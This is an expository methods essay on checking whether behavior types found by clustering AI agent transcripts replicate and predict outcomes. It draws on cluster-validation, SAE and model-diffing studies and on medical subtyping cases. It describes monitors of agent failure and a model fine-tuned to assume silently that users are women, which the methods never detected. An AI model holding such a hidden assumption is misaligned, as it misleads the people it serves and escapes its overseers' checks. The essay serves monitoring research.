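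Before switching to a new naming model, the team should measure how much the old one's results vary on the same data. Jiang and colleagues added ten texts with planted correlations, such as Croatian text full of emojis, to 990 ordinary ones and asked a language model to list any correlations it found. They shuffled the texts ten times, and the model found the planted correlations in some orders but missed them in others. So if a new naming model doesn't report the retry type, the old one might also have missed it on a second run.

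### Transferring old clusters and making new ones

*Validation of cluster analysis results on validation data* (Ullmann, Hennig and Boulesteix, 2021) reviews how researchers in many fields have tested clusters on new data and distinguishes two procedures. In result-based validation, the analyst transfers the old clusters to the new cases, for example by assigning each case to the nearest old k-means center. Applying a fixed written definition of each type to the new cases serves the same purpose. In method-based validation, the analyst runs the same algorithm with the same settings on the new cases alone. Either way, the analyst can compare the old and new clusters on the properties of interest, such as their relative sizes or their association with an outside variable.

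Applying both procedures to the same new cases gives each case two labels. The agreement between the labels measures how stable membership is. In one study that Ullmann and colleagues cite, researchers did this for people with spinal pain and got a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.82, which they considered very good.

Analysts must not look at the new data until the method is final. Ullmann and colleagues found many published studies that broke this rule. Some used the validation result to choose the method, and others chose the method using the whole dataset before splitting it. The more settings an analyst tries, the more likely one of them is to look good by luck. Somewhat worse results on new data are therefore normal, but a large drop suggests that the original results were largely luck.

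For most cases, Ullmann and colleagues suggest splitting a single dataset in half. But finding the same clusters in the second half doesn't show that they hold for data from elsewhere. Finding them in independently collected data is stronger evidence, but a failure to find them there is harder to interpret, because the clusters may have been meaningless or the two datasets may differ.

If one customer's script produced half of the agent runs in the retry cluster, a random split puts some of that customer's runs in both halves, and the cluster will come back. It is safer to put all of a customer's runs in the same half.

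### What an overlap of 0.46 means

Suppose the frozen definition picks out 100 of the held-out runs. The team clusters the held-out runs afresh, and the best-matching new cluster has 90 members, 60 of which are among the 100. The *Jaccard overlap* is the number of runs in both groups divided by the number in at least one of them:

$$J = \frac{60}{100 + 90 - 60} = \frac{60}{130} \approx 0.46$$

It is 1 for identical groups and 0 for groups with no member in common.

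Whether an overlap of 0.46 is high depends on the number of held-out runs. With 1,000 runs, a random group of 90 would contain about 9 of the 100, for an overlap of 9/181, or 0.05. With 200 runs, it would contain about 45, for an overlap of 0.31. The team also chose the best match out of all the new clusters, which raises the overlap expected by chance. A fair comparison therefore also picks the best match from random groups of the same sizes as the new clusters.

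Very different outcomes can produce the same overlap. It would also be 0.46 if the type had merged into something broader, with all 100 runs landing in one new cluster of 217, or if it had broken up, with 46 runs forming their own cluster and the rest scattering. So it's worth reading the 40 runs that went elsewhere and the 30 that joined the cluster.

If 0.46 is well above the chance level, the team can say that the new clustering found some of the same pattern, but it can't treat the membership of individual runs as settled or use the size of either group to estimate how common the behavior is. Ullmann and colleagues write that thresholds for such indices are rarely given and mostly arbitrary, and that the question "is validation successful?" has no simple yes or no answer.

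Masoero, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-Study Replicability in Cluster Analysis*, separate the replicability of a whole clustering from that of a single cluster. For a single cluster, one option is a measure by Christian Hennig. The analyst perturbs the data many times, clusters each version, and averages the Jaccard overlap between the original cluster and its best match. For a whole clustering, there is *prediction strength*. The analyst takes each new cluster and calculates the share of its pairs of members that the old clusters would also have kept together. If the 30 newcomers in the example all came from one other old cluster, the share would be

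$$\frac{60\cdot 59 + 30\cdot 29}{90\cdot 89} \approx 0.55$$

The prediction strength is the lowest share for any of the new clusters, so one bad cluster gives the whole clustering a low score, even if the retry type came back perfectly. In one example from *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (2023), clusters in a cancer dataset validated less well than those in another dataset, partly because two of the cancer clusters were hard to tell apart on the test data. A team that cares about one type should report the share for that type.

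*ERICA* (Sorooshyari, Rivas and Tibshirani, 2026) clusters the whole dataset once for reference, then repeats the split many times, each time clustering a large random part of the data and assigning the left-out cases to the resulting clusters. If a run is left out 40 times and lands in the retry cluster 36 times, its share for that cluster is 0.9. A cluster's score is the average share among the cases that landed in it more often than in any other, and the ERICA statistic is the average of these scores. With two clusters, the statistic can't fall below 0.5 because each case counts only toward its most frequent cluster, so 0.6 would be a poor result.

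Sorooshyari and colleagues found that some clusterings of three sets of gene-expression data from breast tumors did not reproduce, contrary to earlier studies. They call replicability necessary but not sufficient. It may be necessary for trusting a clustering, but a behavior can exist even if no algorithm reliably separates it. For example, if 40 of 20,000 sessions contain false reassurance, k-means with 50 clusters will probably group them into a larger cluster with other sessions, but a grader with a good definition could still find them.

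All of these subsamples come from the same dataset, so they share its peculiarities. Masoero and colleagues point out that high scores within each study don't guarantee that the clusters carry over from one study to another. They learn clusters separately in two studies, then compare how the two sets divide the second study's cases. The result can differ if the first study's cases are used instead.

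### Descriptions that have to predict something

Finding some runs that match a definition is a weak result. A grader that wrongly flags 2% of runs will flag about 10 in 500 even when the behavior doesn't exist. The test is much stronger if the definition also predicts where the cases will turn up.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, ran such a test on descriptions of how two models differ. They gave both models the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat and compared two methods for finding differences. In the first, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, an algorithm clusters those differences, and a language model summarizes each cluster in one statement. The second is an adapted version of Jiang and colleagues' SAE method. Both methods produce hypotheses of the form "Model A does X more than Model ...".

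For each of 500 new prompts, a judge model then read both answers and gave a verdict $J$. The verdict is 1 if the behavior applies more strongly to the model that the hypothesis names, -1 if it applies more strongly to the other model, and 0 if it is absent from both. With $n$ prompts, the two scores are

$$\text{frequency} = \frac{\#\{J \neq 0\}}{n}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{\#\{J = 1\}}{\#\{J \neq 0\}}$$

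Frequency is how often the behavior appears at all, and accuracy is how often the hypothesis names the right model when it does.

One pair was Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and a version of it further trained on risky financial advice. Both methods found that the retrained model gave harmful advice. This hypothesis had a frequency of 3.4%, or 17 of the 500 prompts, and an accuracy of 100%, meaning the judge named the retrained model in all 17. Random errors by the judge can't explain this, because they would have pointed to the original model about half the time. With only 17 cases, though, the result is also compatible with a true accuracy of about 80%.

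Earlier comparisons often combined the two scores into a difference in how often the models show a behavior. Here that difference would be 3.4 percentage points. A hypothesis that applied to every prompt and named the right model 51.7% of the time would get the same figure but be almost useless for telling the models apart. The low frequency also depends on the prompts, since questions about money would presumably have brought out the harmful advice more often.

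Kempf and colleagues also compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and checked one hypothesis, that the newer version used more tables, without a language model. A simple text search found tables in 0.7% of the older version's answers and 13.9% of the newer version's, roughly in line with the 11.4% frequency from the judge. The language-model method described this difference as using tables "to present organized and structured information", while the SAE method described it as more pipe and hyphen characters, which draw tables in plain text. Matching types by name would have counted these as two findings, so it is better to match them by which answers they pick out.

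In a third pair, neither method found the main difference, which was that researchers had trained a version of Google's Gemma-2-9b-it to assume, without saying so, that the user was a woman. Both methods reported that the retrained model gave shorter and less detailed answers and sometimes repeated itself or broke off. The language-model method also reported factual errors, with an accuracy of 72.0% and a frequency of 26.5%. These differences were real, but they were side effects of the training. Kempf and colleagues found that the model never put the assumption into words on their prompts, few of which gave it a reason to. Held-out prompts can test only hypotheses that someone has proposed, so good scores on them did not show that the methods had found the most important difference.

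### SAEs trained twice

SAE latents also depend on the random numbers that training starts from. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random seed. When the SAEs had 131,000 latents and were trained on part of Llama 3 8B, those with different seeds shared only 30% of their latents. TopK SAEs, which allow only a fixed number of latents to be active at once, depended more on the seed than an older design did, even at equal sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a set of latents is a useful way to divide up a model's activations but should not be taken as a complete list of the features the model really uses.

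A candidate type based on one latent may have no counterpart in a second SAE. How much this matters depends on the latent. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each latent was to have a similar counterpart in an independently trained SAE. The stable latents accounted for most of the reconstruction of the activations. Unstable latents contributed little individually and mostly responded to rare details of wording.

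But Gerasimov and colleagues don't dismiss the unstable latents as noise, because a group of them can describe something that comes back even though no single latent does. Imagine that a model represents hedging and apologizing as two perpendicular directions in a plane. One SAE might learn these directions, and another might learn the same pair turned by 45 degrees. The cosine similarity between any old direction and any new one is then at most 0.71 (identical directions would have 1). If the matching rule requires 0.8, none of the latents match, although both SAEs describe the same plane. A team whose latent doesn't come back should therefore check whether several new latents together pick out the same transcripts.

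Recurrence isn't enough to show that a type is real either, because random directions can do surprisingly well. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained SAEs with versions whose encoder or decoder stays frozen at random values. When a classifier had only five latents from which to predict a property of a text, the frozen versions were just 3 to 8% behind the fully trained SAEs. A version whose decoder could move only slightly from its random start also preserved the language model's predictions about as well as ordinary SAEs, and sometimes better.

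If a latent predicts the retry behavior on held-out runs, the association is probably real. But that doesn't show that training discovered a unit for retrying, because among tens of thousands of random directions, some may line up with almost any property. The team should pick the best latents from a frozen SAE in the same way and see how much worse they predict the behavior.

### Agreement between people and between taxonomies

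People can also replicate a type, by labeling the same runs alike or by arriving independently at the same list of failures. Raw agreement can mislead. Suppose two annotators each mark 10% of runs as false reassurance and agree on 90% of all runs. If both had marked their 10% at random, they would still have agreed on $0.1^2 + 0.9^2 = 82\%$. Kappa measures how much of the remaining room they filled:

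$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44$$

A high kappa shows that the definition is clear enough for other people to apply, but not that the category is a natural unit. Two people with a word counter would agree perfectly on which runs exceed 1,000 words, even though that cutoff is arbitrary.

Agreement between whole taxonomies seems more impressive. MAST, a well-known taxonomy, lists 14 ways in which systems of several AI agents fail, grouped into specification issues, misalignment between the agents, and verification failures. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) sorts more than sixty named categories from 27 papers on agent failures, including MAST, into six clusters. It argues that agreement among independent annotation efforts is better evidence for its taxonomy than any one team's internal consistency.

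This argument has some support, since two separately developed lists of tool-use errors, one with seven categories and one with four, overlap substantially. But Albayaydh and colleagues built their six clusters from the categories in these papers, so it is no surprise that MAST's headings fit the clusters well, and the fit adds little to the evidence. The teams that made the lists may also have read one another's work or studied agents that run on the same few language models. Albayaydh and colleagues accept that another team might draw the boundaries differently.

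Shared language models are a bigger problem when the taxonomies come from automated pipelines. Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, tried to recover eight failure modes that experts had defined for 100 simulated videos of kitchen robots. Gemini 2.5 Pro explained the failure in each video. OpenAI's o4-mini then sorted the explanations into types several times, with differently worded prompts, and merged the results into one taxonomy. To measure coverage, Gupta and colleagues had a language model score how similar each discovered type was to each expert type, then averaged the best score for each expert type. The merged taxonomy scored 1.0, the maximum, while four single runs averaged 0.90.

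The model that scored the similarity was also o4-mini, so its scores may be biased toward distinctions it tends to make. Vague types could also score well. A standard topic-modeling program, with clusters named by a language model, produced only four types, including "Robot planning failures", "Robot task failures" and "Flawed robot plans". Their coverage was still 0.875, close to the average for a single run. The increase from 0.90 to 1.0 may well be an improvement, but coverage near 0.9 is weak evidence that a pipeline has found the experts' categories.

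Gupta and colleagues ran the same method on 1,500 dashcam videos of crashes and near misses, and the types it found closely resembled those on a list that the US Department of Transportation had published. They note that the method was given no labels, but the language models had very likely been trained on text about rear-end collisions and right-of-way violations, perhaps including that list. In a better test, experts who haven't seen the discovered types would sort the same videos, so that the comparison could cover which videos belong to each type as well as what the types are called.

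### Four types of depression

A type can pass the test with a frozen definition and still be in doubt, as a case from psychiatry shows. *Resting-state connectivity biomarkers define neurophysiological subtypes of depression* (Drysdale, Grosenick and colleagues, 2016) reported four "biotypes" of depression based on brain scans. The types had different symptom profiles and predicted who would respond to magnetic brain stimulation, so the finding could have mattered to patients.

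Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression*, describe how the original team found the types. For each of 220 patients, the team had roughly 35,000 measures of how strongly the activity in two brain regions rose and fell together. It kept the 178 that correlated most with 17 symptom ratings. It then used canonical correlation analysis to find a weighted sum of the brain measures and a weighted sum of the symptom ratings that correlated as strongly as possible, and then a second such pair. The team clustered the patients on the first two brain sums, and four clusters scored best.

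Drysdale and colleagues had also set aside 92 patients. A classifier assigned them to the four types from their scans alone, and each type's symptoms resembled those of the same type in the first group. Dinga and colleagues accept this as indirect evidence of a real link between brain connectivity and symptoms. The result doesn't show that there are four types, or any types, because any four regions of a continuous scale would also have their own typical symptoms in new patients.

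Dinga and colleagues applied the procedure to 187 Dutch patients with depression, anxiety or both. They kept 150 of 37,675 brain measures and got correlations of 0.99 and 0.97 between the brain sums and the symptom sums. They then shuffled the symptoms among the patients and repeated the whole procedure, including the selection of measures, 1,999 times. The shuffled data often gave correlations this high (p = 0.64 for the first pair). A conventional test that ignored the selection step, another case of double dipping, gave p < 0.0001 on the original data. On patients left out of the fitting, the two correlations averaged 0.07 and -0.07. With so many measures for so few people, some weighted sum will fit almost perfectly by luck. Textbooks recommend at least 10 people per variable, and this procedure had about 1.3.

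The best clustering of the Dutch patients had three groups and a silhouette score of 0.34. To check whether data without distinct groups could score as well, Dinga and colleagues simulated patients from a single bell-shaped distribution and clustered them the same way. The best silhouette score was at least as high as the real one in 19% of the simulations, and the best score on a second index was at least as high in 45%. Group membership was also unstable, and repeating the whole procedure with one patient left out could noticeably change the result. The original team had tested stability too, but only after selecting the measures and computing the sums, so its test could not detect instability in those steps.

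The four biotypes could still exist. Drysdale and colleagues studied people with active, treatment-resistant depression. In the Dutch sample, a quarter had an anxiety disorder without depression, and 30% were not currently depressed by the usual cutoff. The symptom questionnaire was also different, and the scans came from four sites. Dinga and colleagues say that their study is not a direct replication, and they did not try to repeat the treatment prediction. Their conclusion rests on the fact that the method can produce correlations near 1 and clear clusters even when there is nothing to find. This removes much of the original evidence for distinct types, though not the evidence from the 92 patients for a link between scans and symptoms.

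Later studies haven't settled the number of types. *Identification of depression subtypes and relevant brain regions using a data-driven approach* (Tokuda, Yoshimoto and colleagues, 2018) reports three, and *Personalized brain circuit scores identify clinically distinct biotypes in depression and anxiety* reports six among 801 people with depression or anxiety. Their data and methods differ, so the counts don't refute one another, but neither study replicated the four types.

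Dinga and colleagues suggest using the continuous scores instead of types. If patients are sorted into types, a small change that moves someone across a border could lower their predicted chance of responding to treatment from 80% to 20%. A monitoring team can likewise rank runs by how strongly they show repeated retries, without deciding where the type begins.

### Artifacts that come back every time

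Dinga and colleagues also point out that cluster membership can be stable when there are no real clusters. The 200 normal draws, for example, form a single group, but k-means puts its border near zero in every new sample. If we label the points in one sample with its own border and then with the border from another sample, typically only about 5% of the labels change, which gives a Jaccard overlap of about 0.9. That is roughly twice the overlap in the retry example.

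Surface features are just as persistent. The Qwen model retrained on financial advice wrote answers averaging 68 tokens, compared with 496 for the original. Suppose clustering both models' answers had produced a type called "dismissive replies" that were really just short. If the grader and the annotators all mistook shortness for dismissiveness, the grader might well apply the definition consistently in every new batch, and the annotators might agree on it.

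Changing tools helps only if the new tool doesn't have the same flaw as the old one. If the model that summarizes the runs tends to describe any long session as "struggling", embedding the same summaries differently will still produce a cluster of "struggling" agents. The team would have to replace the summarizer or analyze the raw runs directly.

New data are most useful when they lack the suspected cause of the artifact. If the March retries might all come from one server that returned the same error for a week, the team should look at runs on other servers. Ten thousand more runs from that week would mainly give a more precise estimate of how often the server failed.

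## Does the type predict an outcome that was not used to find it?

A type can recur in every new batch without predicting whether the runs went well. To test whether the retry type predicts this, the team settles the type's definition and chooses one outcome, such as whether the project's own tests pass at the end, before looking at any results. It then checks whether adding the type to simple variables, such as the task and the run's length, improves predictions of that outcome on held-out runs.

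Picking the outcome in advance matters because a team with many outcomes to choose from will usually find one that the type seems to predict. If a type predicts nothing and the team tests it on 20 independent outcomes, the chance that at least one passes the usual 5% significance threshold is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%.

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) applies this kind of test to two small open models solving math problems. It tests whether the first 512 tokens of a model's reasoning help predict if the attempt will succeed. The baseline used the problem's official difficulty level, its topic, five counts taken from its text, and which model was solving it. The second prediction added 15 measurements from the early reasoning, such as how uncertain the model was about each next token. Bulut decided beforehand that the 95% interval for the gain in AUROC had to exclude zero,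 and used the test problems only once. AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.85, but the interval for the gain included zero (-0.054 to +0.167). For another outcome, whether fresh attempts limited to 4,096 tokens mostly succeeded, AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.78. Adding variables that carry little information can lower AUROC because the predictor fits the noise in them. However, there were only 17 test problems, and the first interval does not rule out a moderate gain.

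Grading errors can also cause a disappointing result. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that random labeling errors in a predictor weaken its association with the outcome. Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs show the retry behavior, and 60% of those fail, compared with 30% of the rest. If the grader catches 80 of the 100 and wrongly flags 5% of the others, the failure rates will be about 49% for flagged runs and 31% for unflagged runs, which shrinks the gap from 30 percentage points to about 18.

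Statisticians can correct for measurement error in a predictor by measuring it twice. The correction in *When Predictions Become Regressors* (2026) requires the errors in the two measurements to be independent, and they may not be when the same pretrained model makes both. Using one grader twice will not help much if it gets the same runs wrong both times.

### Splits and leaks

The result depends on which runs the team holds out. If attempts at the same task appear in both the training and test sets, a flexible model can learn that attempts at that task usually fail, which improves its test score. All attempts at a task should therefore stay in the same set, as should all runs from one customer. Different tasks can also be related. For example, two bugs in the same code repository may share a broken test setup, in which case it is safer to hold out whole repositories.

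A split by time, with earlier runs for fitting and later ones for testing, is closest to how a monitoring team will use the result. A random split lets the model learn from Tuesday morning's outage and then predict failures on Tuesday afternoon. (Forecasting how often a behavior will occur after release is a harder problem, and a good AUROC doesn't solve it.)

None of these splits helps if the outcome measure is partly based on the behavior that defines the type. Suppose a language model reads a transcript and labels the agent dismissive and the user dissatisfied. If the user never expressed dissatisfaction, the model may have inferred it from the agent's dismissive tone, in which case the two labels will agree regardless of how the user felt. Psychologists call this criterion contamination. *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated* (2025) describes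 it in studies that compare a language model's depression scores with a clinician's ratings, where basing both on the same diagnostic interview inflates the agreement.

A model's answers to separate questions may not be independent. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 language models graded 2,377 student essays. When a model gave several sub-scores in a single call, a common impression influenced all of them, which researchers on human grading call halo. Scoring each dimension in its own call halved the halo. It is still unclear whether the models show more halo than trained human graders.

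Using a different model to score the outcome helps only partly. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models acting as judges overrated weaker models because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. The safest outcomes don't depend on a language model's judgment, such as whether the tests pass or whether the user undoes the agent's changes the next day. If a model has to score the outcome, it should see only what happened after the behavior and not be told the type.

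### Predictors that recognize hard tasks

Several systems try to predict during a run whether an agent will fail, often with reported AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.94. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of this accuracy comes from recognizing hard tasks. The paper studies failure predictors rather than clusters, but the same question applies to any behavior type that seems to predict failure.

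Their opening example uses two tasks from Django, a web framework written in Python. The same agent tried each task ten times, solving one nine times and the other only once. Now give every run of the easy task a failure score of 0.1 and every run of the hard task a score of 0.9, without looking at any of the runs. There are 10 failed runs and 10 successful ones, which makes 100 pairs:

- In 81 pairs, the failed run comes from the hard task and the successful run from the easy one, so the score ranks them correctly.
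- In 1 pair it is the other way round, and the score gets it wrong.
- In 18 pairs, both runs come from the same task and have the same score. AUROC counts such ties as half.

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{81 + 18/2}{100} = 0.90$$

Within either task, every pair of attempts is tied, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5. The score can't predict which attempt at a task will fail, even though it separates the two tasks very well.

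A behavior type can get its predictive power the same way. Suppose the agent keeps repeating failed commands in 8 of the 10 runs on the hard task and 2 of the 10 on the easy one, and that within each task these retries are unrelated to success. On average, 74% of the runs with the retry type will fail, compared with 26% of the others. But if we already know which task the agent is working on, knowing the type doesn't help us predict whether the run will fail.

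Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues write the overall, or pooled, AUROC as a weighted average:

$$A_{\text{pool}} = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{cross}}$$

Here $w$ is the share of pairs in which the same model attempted the same task. It is 0.18 in the Django example but tiny in a benchmark with hundreds or thousands of tasks. In the collections they studied, more than 99.93% of the pairs involved different tasks or different models. With $w$ at 0.00068, raising the within-task AUROC from 0.5 to a perfect 1, without changing the other comparisons, would increase the pooled AUROC by only about 0.0003.

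The collections included 80,036 coding runs by three Llama models using the SWE-agent framework, 67,074 runs by Qwen3-Coder, and 6,834 runs by 17 models on tasks from ten domains. All contain repeated attempts at the same task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested their own predictors alongside monitors that others had developed. They rebuilt one of these monitors, Automata, from its published description and ran another, EarlyEval, as released.

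| Predictor | Runs | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of the task, ignoring the run | SWE-agent | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| EarlyEval before the agent acts | Qwen3-Coder | up to 0.72 | 0.500 |
| Automata after 1 turn | SWE-agent | 0.565 | 0.507 |
| Own predictor after 5 turns | SWE-agent | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| Own predictor after 20 turns | SWE-agent | 0.746 | 0.653 |

The top row is a "difficulty oracle", which scores each run by how often the same model failed at the same task. It has by far the best pooled result in the table, even though it uses no information from the run itself.

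Early in a run, within-task AUROCs were mostly between 0.50 and 0.55. Classifiers trained on the agent's activations did no better, averaging 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for another, although the same activations encoded the repository and the length of the run so far almost perfectly. For the second model, the data make a true value above about 0.554 unlikely, though a value near 0.53 is still possible. Prediction improved as runs went on, at least for the SWE-agent runs. Across the 17 models, within-task AUROC fell as capability rose, from 0.832 for the weakest model to 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest.

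In the 17-model collection, the failure rate from a model's other attempts at the task gave a pooled AUROC of 0.894, and adding features of the complete run raised it to 0.923. The run features alone reached 0.726, but much of the information in them was available before the agent started, so that score alone doesn't show that the predictor relied on the agent's behavior.

Some of the apparent early signal in Automata came from information about each run's final length. The original evaluation cut each run at a fixed fraction of that length, so the number of turns shown revealed the total. For example, if a quarter of a run is ten turns, the whole run has forty. A live monitor can't make this cut because the final length isn't known yet. At the 25% mark, the AUROC was 0.630. It was 0.566 when Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues instead cut the runs after a fixed number of turns, showing the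 predictor about as much of each run. Final length alone gave an AUROC of 0.614. Types computed from finished runs have the same problem if a team wants to use them on runs in progress.

Bulut had found a similar drop in math reasoning. A classifier that read a model's activations at the fourth token, rebuilt to match a published one, had a pooled AUROC of 0.849, but its AUROC was 0.496 when comparing attempts at the same problem. Bulut also points out that with one attempt per problem there are no within-problem pairs, so even a very high AUROC cannot show that a predictor detects anything specific to the attempt. Deployment data usually has this limitation because few users submit an identical task twice. A monitoring team would have to rerun a sample of tasks several times each, and only tasks that the agent sometimes solves and sometimes doesn't would be informative.

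### Which decisions a prediction can support

Knowing that a task is hard helps a team decide whether to attempt it, which model to use and how much compute to allow. To decide whether to stop a run in progress, the team needs to know whether that attempt is going worse than another attempt would.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared the two uses by replaying recorded runs under a fixed token budget and counting how many different tasks were solved. For the model Qwen3.6, a policy that favored tasks with a good chance of success relative to the tokens they needed solved 162 tasks with 2 million tokens, while going through the tasks in turn solved 53. For another model, Laguna-XS.2, they also tried stopping runs after five turns if Automata rated them poorly. This solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than the first policy, and no more than going through the tasks in turn. Combining the two policies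 solved no more tasks than the first policy alone.

They then simulated monitors of varying quality to find how good one must be for stopping runs early to help. The threshold was a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens and about 0.93 with 5 million, while real early monitors scored only 0.50 to 0.55. The exact thresholds are specific to these data and budgets, and for the Qwen3-Coder runs even a perfect monitor brought no benefit at budgets from 2 to 10 million tokens. The policies that chose tasks were also given each task's average token use in advance, an advantage they would not have in practice.

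Stopping runs early requires a highly accurate predictor, partly because stopping a good run loses its solution and wastes the tokens already used. Accuracy matters less when a team uses the retry type to choose which runs a person reads first. A mistake then wastes only a few minutes, so a within-task AUROC of 0.65 might well be useful. But redirecting the agent can do harm even when the predictor is accurate, because it can disrupt runs that would have succeeded.

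### Longer runs and failure

Whether a type predicts an outcome can depend heavily on what the comparison holds fixed, and run length is an example. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) found that failed runs of three coding agents were consistently longer than successful ones. A team might reasonably take this as support for a type called "agent gets stuck".

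Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, checked the finding on 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the same 500 tasks. For all 19 agents, failed runs were longer than successful ones, by between 14% and 112%. But when they compared different agents on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, the successful runs were longer on 63% of the tasks, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for the failed runs.

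Both results can be true at once. In this made-up example, every agent needs more steps on harder tasks, and the stronger agent takes more steps on everything:

| Task | Stronger agent | Weaker agent |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30 steps, solved | 20 steps, solved |
| Medium | 44 steps, solved | 36 steps, failed |
| Hard | 60 steps, failed | 50 steps, failed |

Each agent's failed runs were longer on average than its successful ones. The stronger agent's one failure took 60 steps, while its successes averaged 37. The weaker agent's failures averaged 43 steps, and its one success took 20. But on the medium task, the only one where the agents' results differed, the successful run was longer.

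Comparing one agent's runs across tasks mixes the effect of length with that of task difficulty, and comparing agents on one task mixes it with ability. Mehtiyev and Assunção had only one run per agent and task, so they could not hold both difficulty and ability fixed. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues could, and found that the length of a run over its first ten turns predicted the outcome within a task about as well as chance (AUROC about 0.50). This result does not show whether a run that eventually becomes unusually long for its task and agent is more likely to fail.

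Mehtiyev and Assunção recommend looking at the structure of a run instead. They found that agents that spent more of their first ten steps editing code solved fewer tasks (a rank correlation of -0.78), and they suggest that a monitor could flag early editing. I expect this flag would work poorly on their own data, because they also found that agents barely adjust their strategy to the task.

One agent, built on Claude 3 Opus, starts editing immediately on almost every task. The flag would mark nearly all its runs, successful or not, so it would mostly identify the agent. Early editing may still predict success within a single agent's runs, but a correlation across 19 agents can't show that.

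### Predicting the type from the prompt

The tests so far use a type to predict what happens afterwards. A short exploratory project on chats with Google's Gemini models instead tried to predict the types from what the user had written.

The researchers split each of 100,000 transcripts into the user's messages, the model's reasoning and its responses. A language model listed 10 to 20 notable features of each part, such as "backtracks in reasoning" or "uses emojis". The researchers embedded the features, clustered them separately for each part, and had a language model name each cluster from 100 random members. The model that listed the features saw only one part at a time, so it could not guess a feature of the response from the user's message.

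Many of the clusters looked coherent. In some, Gemini's reasoning was about how many tokens it had left or whether a scenario was real or a roleplay, and in others it got stuck in a loop. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict each of the 1,000 most common clusters for the reasoning and for the responses from the features of the user's messages. This mostly failed. Most of the exceptions were obvious, such as responses in Portuguese after messages in Portuguese, or HTTP status codes when the user had mentioned an API.

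The classifiers were scored by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are right) and recall (the share of true cases that get flagged). F1 tends to be low for rare behaviors. Suppose a behavior occurs in 1,000 of the 100,000 transcripts, and a classifier finds 500 of them while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. Its recall is 0.50, but its precision is 500/2,480, or about 0.20, so its F1 is about 0.29. Yet the behavior is 20 times as common in the flagged transcripts as in the whole collection. A low F1 therefore doesn't mean that the user's messages carry no information about the behavior.

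Inaccurate labels may also cause poor predictions. A model that lists at most 20 features per response will leave out many that are present, so a response can contain hedging without "hedging" appearing on its list. Having the model list the features of the same responses twice is one way to check for this. If a cluster often appears in only one of the two lists, no classifier could have predicted it well.

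Even with good labels, the prediction can fail for a behavior that is real. If Gemini gets stuck in a loop on 1% of attempts at any prompt, we can't predict from the prompt when it will happen, but the loops still waste the user's time. Running the same prompts many times would show whether the rate differs between them. If it doesn't, the failed prediction is not evidence against the type.

Successful prediction would not have been strong evidence for a type either. A cluster of Portuguese responses is easy to predict because it reflects the user's language, but it describes nothing distinctive about how Gemini behaves. A better test for the clusters about loops and roleplay would be whether they predict something later, such as the user giving up or repeating a question.

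### Diabetes subtypes and the choice between a type and a scale

Even a type that predicts a later outcome may predict it less well than the measurements used to find the type. In a well-studied example from medicine, *Novel subgroups of adult-onset diabetes and their association with outcomes*, Ahlqvist, Storm and colleagues (2018) clustered 8,980 newly diagnosed patients in Sweden using six variables: age at diagnosis, body mass index, a long-term measure of blood sugar called HbA1c, an antibody, and estimates of insulin production and insulin resistance. They found five clusters, one defined by the antibody and four within what doctors usually call type 2 diabetes.

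The same clusters appeared in three other groups of patients, and they differed in outcomes that the clustering had not used. Patients in the most insulin-resistant cluster had a higher risk of kidney disease than those in the two mild clusters, and patients in the insulin-deficient cluster had the highest risk of eye damage. This is much stronger evidence than most candidate types in AI monitoring have.

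*Disease progression and treatment response in data-driven subgroups of type 2 diabetes* (Dennis, Shields and colleagues, 2019) repeated the clustering in a drug trial with 4,351 participants, found similar clusters, and compared them with simpler predictors. The clusters explained 8% of the variation in how blood sugar worsened over time, while age at diagnosis alone explained 9%. For chronic kidney disease, the clusters had a C-statistic (a version of AUROC for the time until an event) of 0.58, compared with 0.90 for kidney function at the start of the trial.

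The kidney comparison puts the clusters at a slight disadvantage. Dennis and colleagues defined the disease as kidney function falling below a fixed level, so patients who started just above that level needed the smallest decline to meet the definition. But after adjusting for the starting level, they found no evidence that the clusters differed in how soon the disease appeared. The trial had also excluded people with kidney problems, which may have hidden differences that other studies did find.

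A harder test is whether the clusters help choose a drug. Dennis and colleagues used the first trial to build two rules for picking the best of three drugs, one based on the clusters and the other on sex, age, body mass index and HbA1c. They tested both rules on a second trial, which had assigned the drugs at random. Patients who happened to get the drug the cluster rule would have picked had an HbA1c benefit of 1.8 mmol/mol over the others. For the other rule, the benefit was 3.9 mmol/mol.

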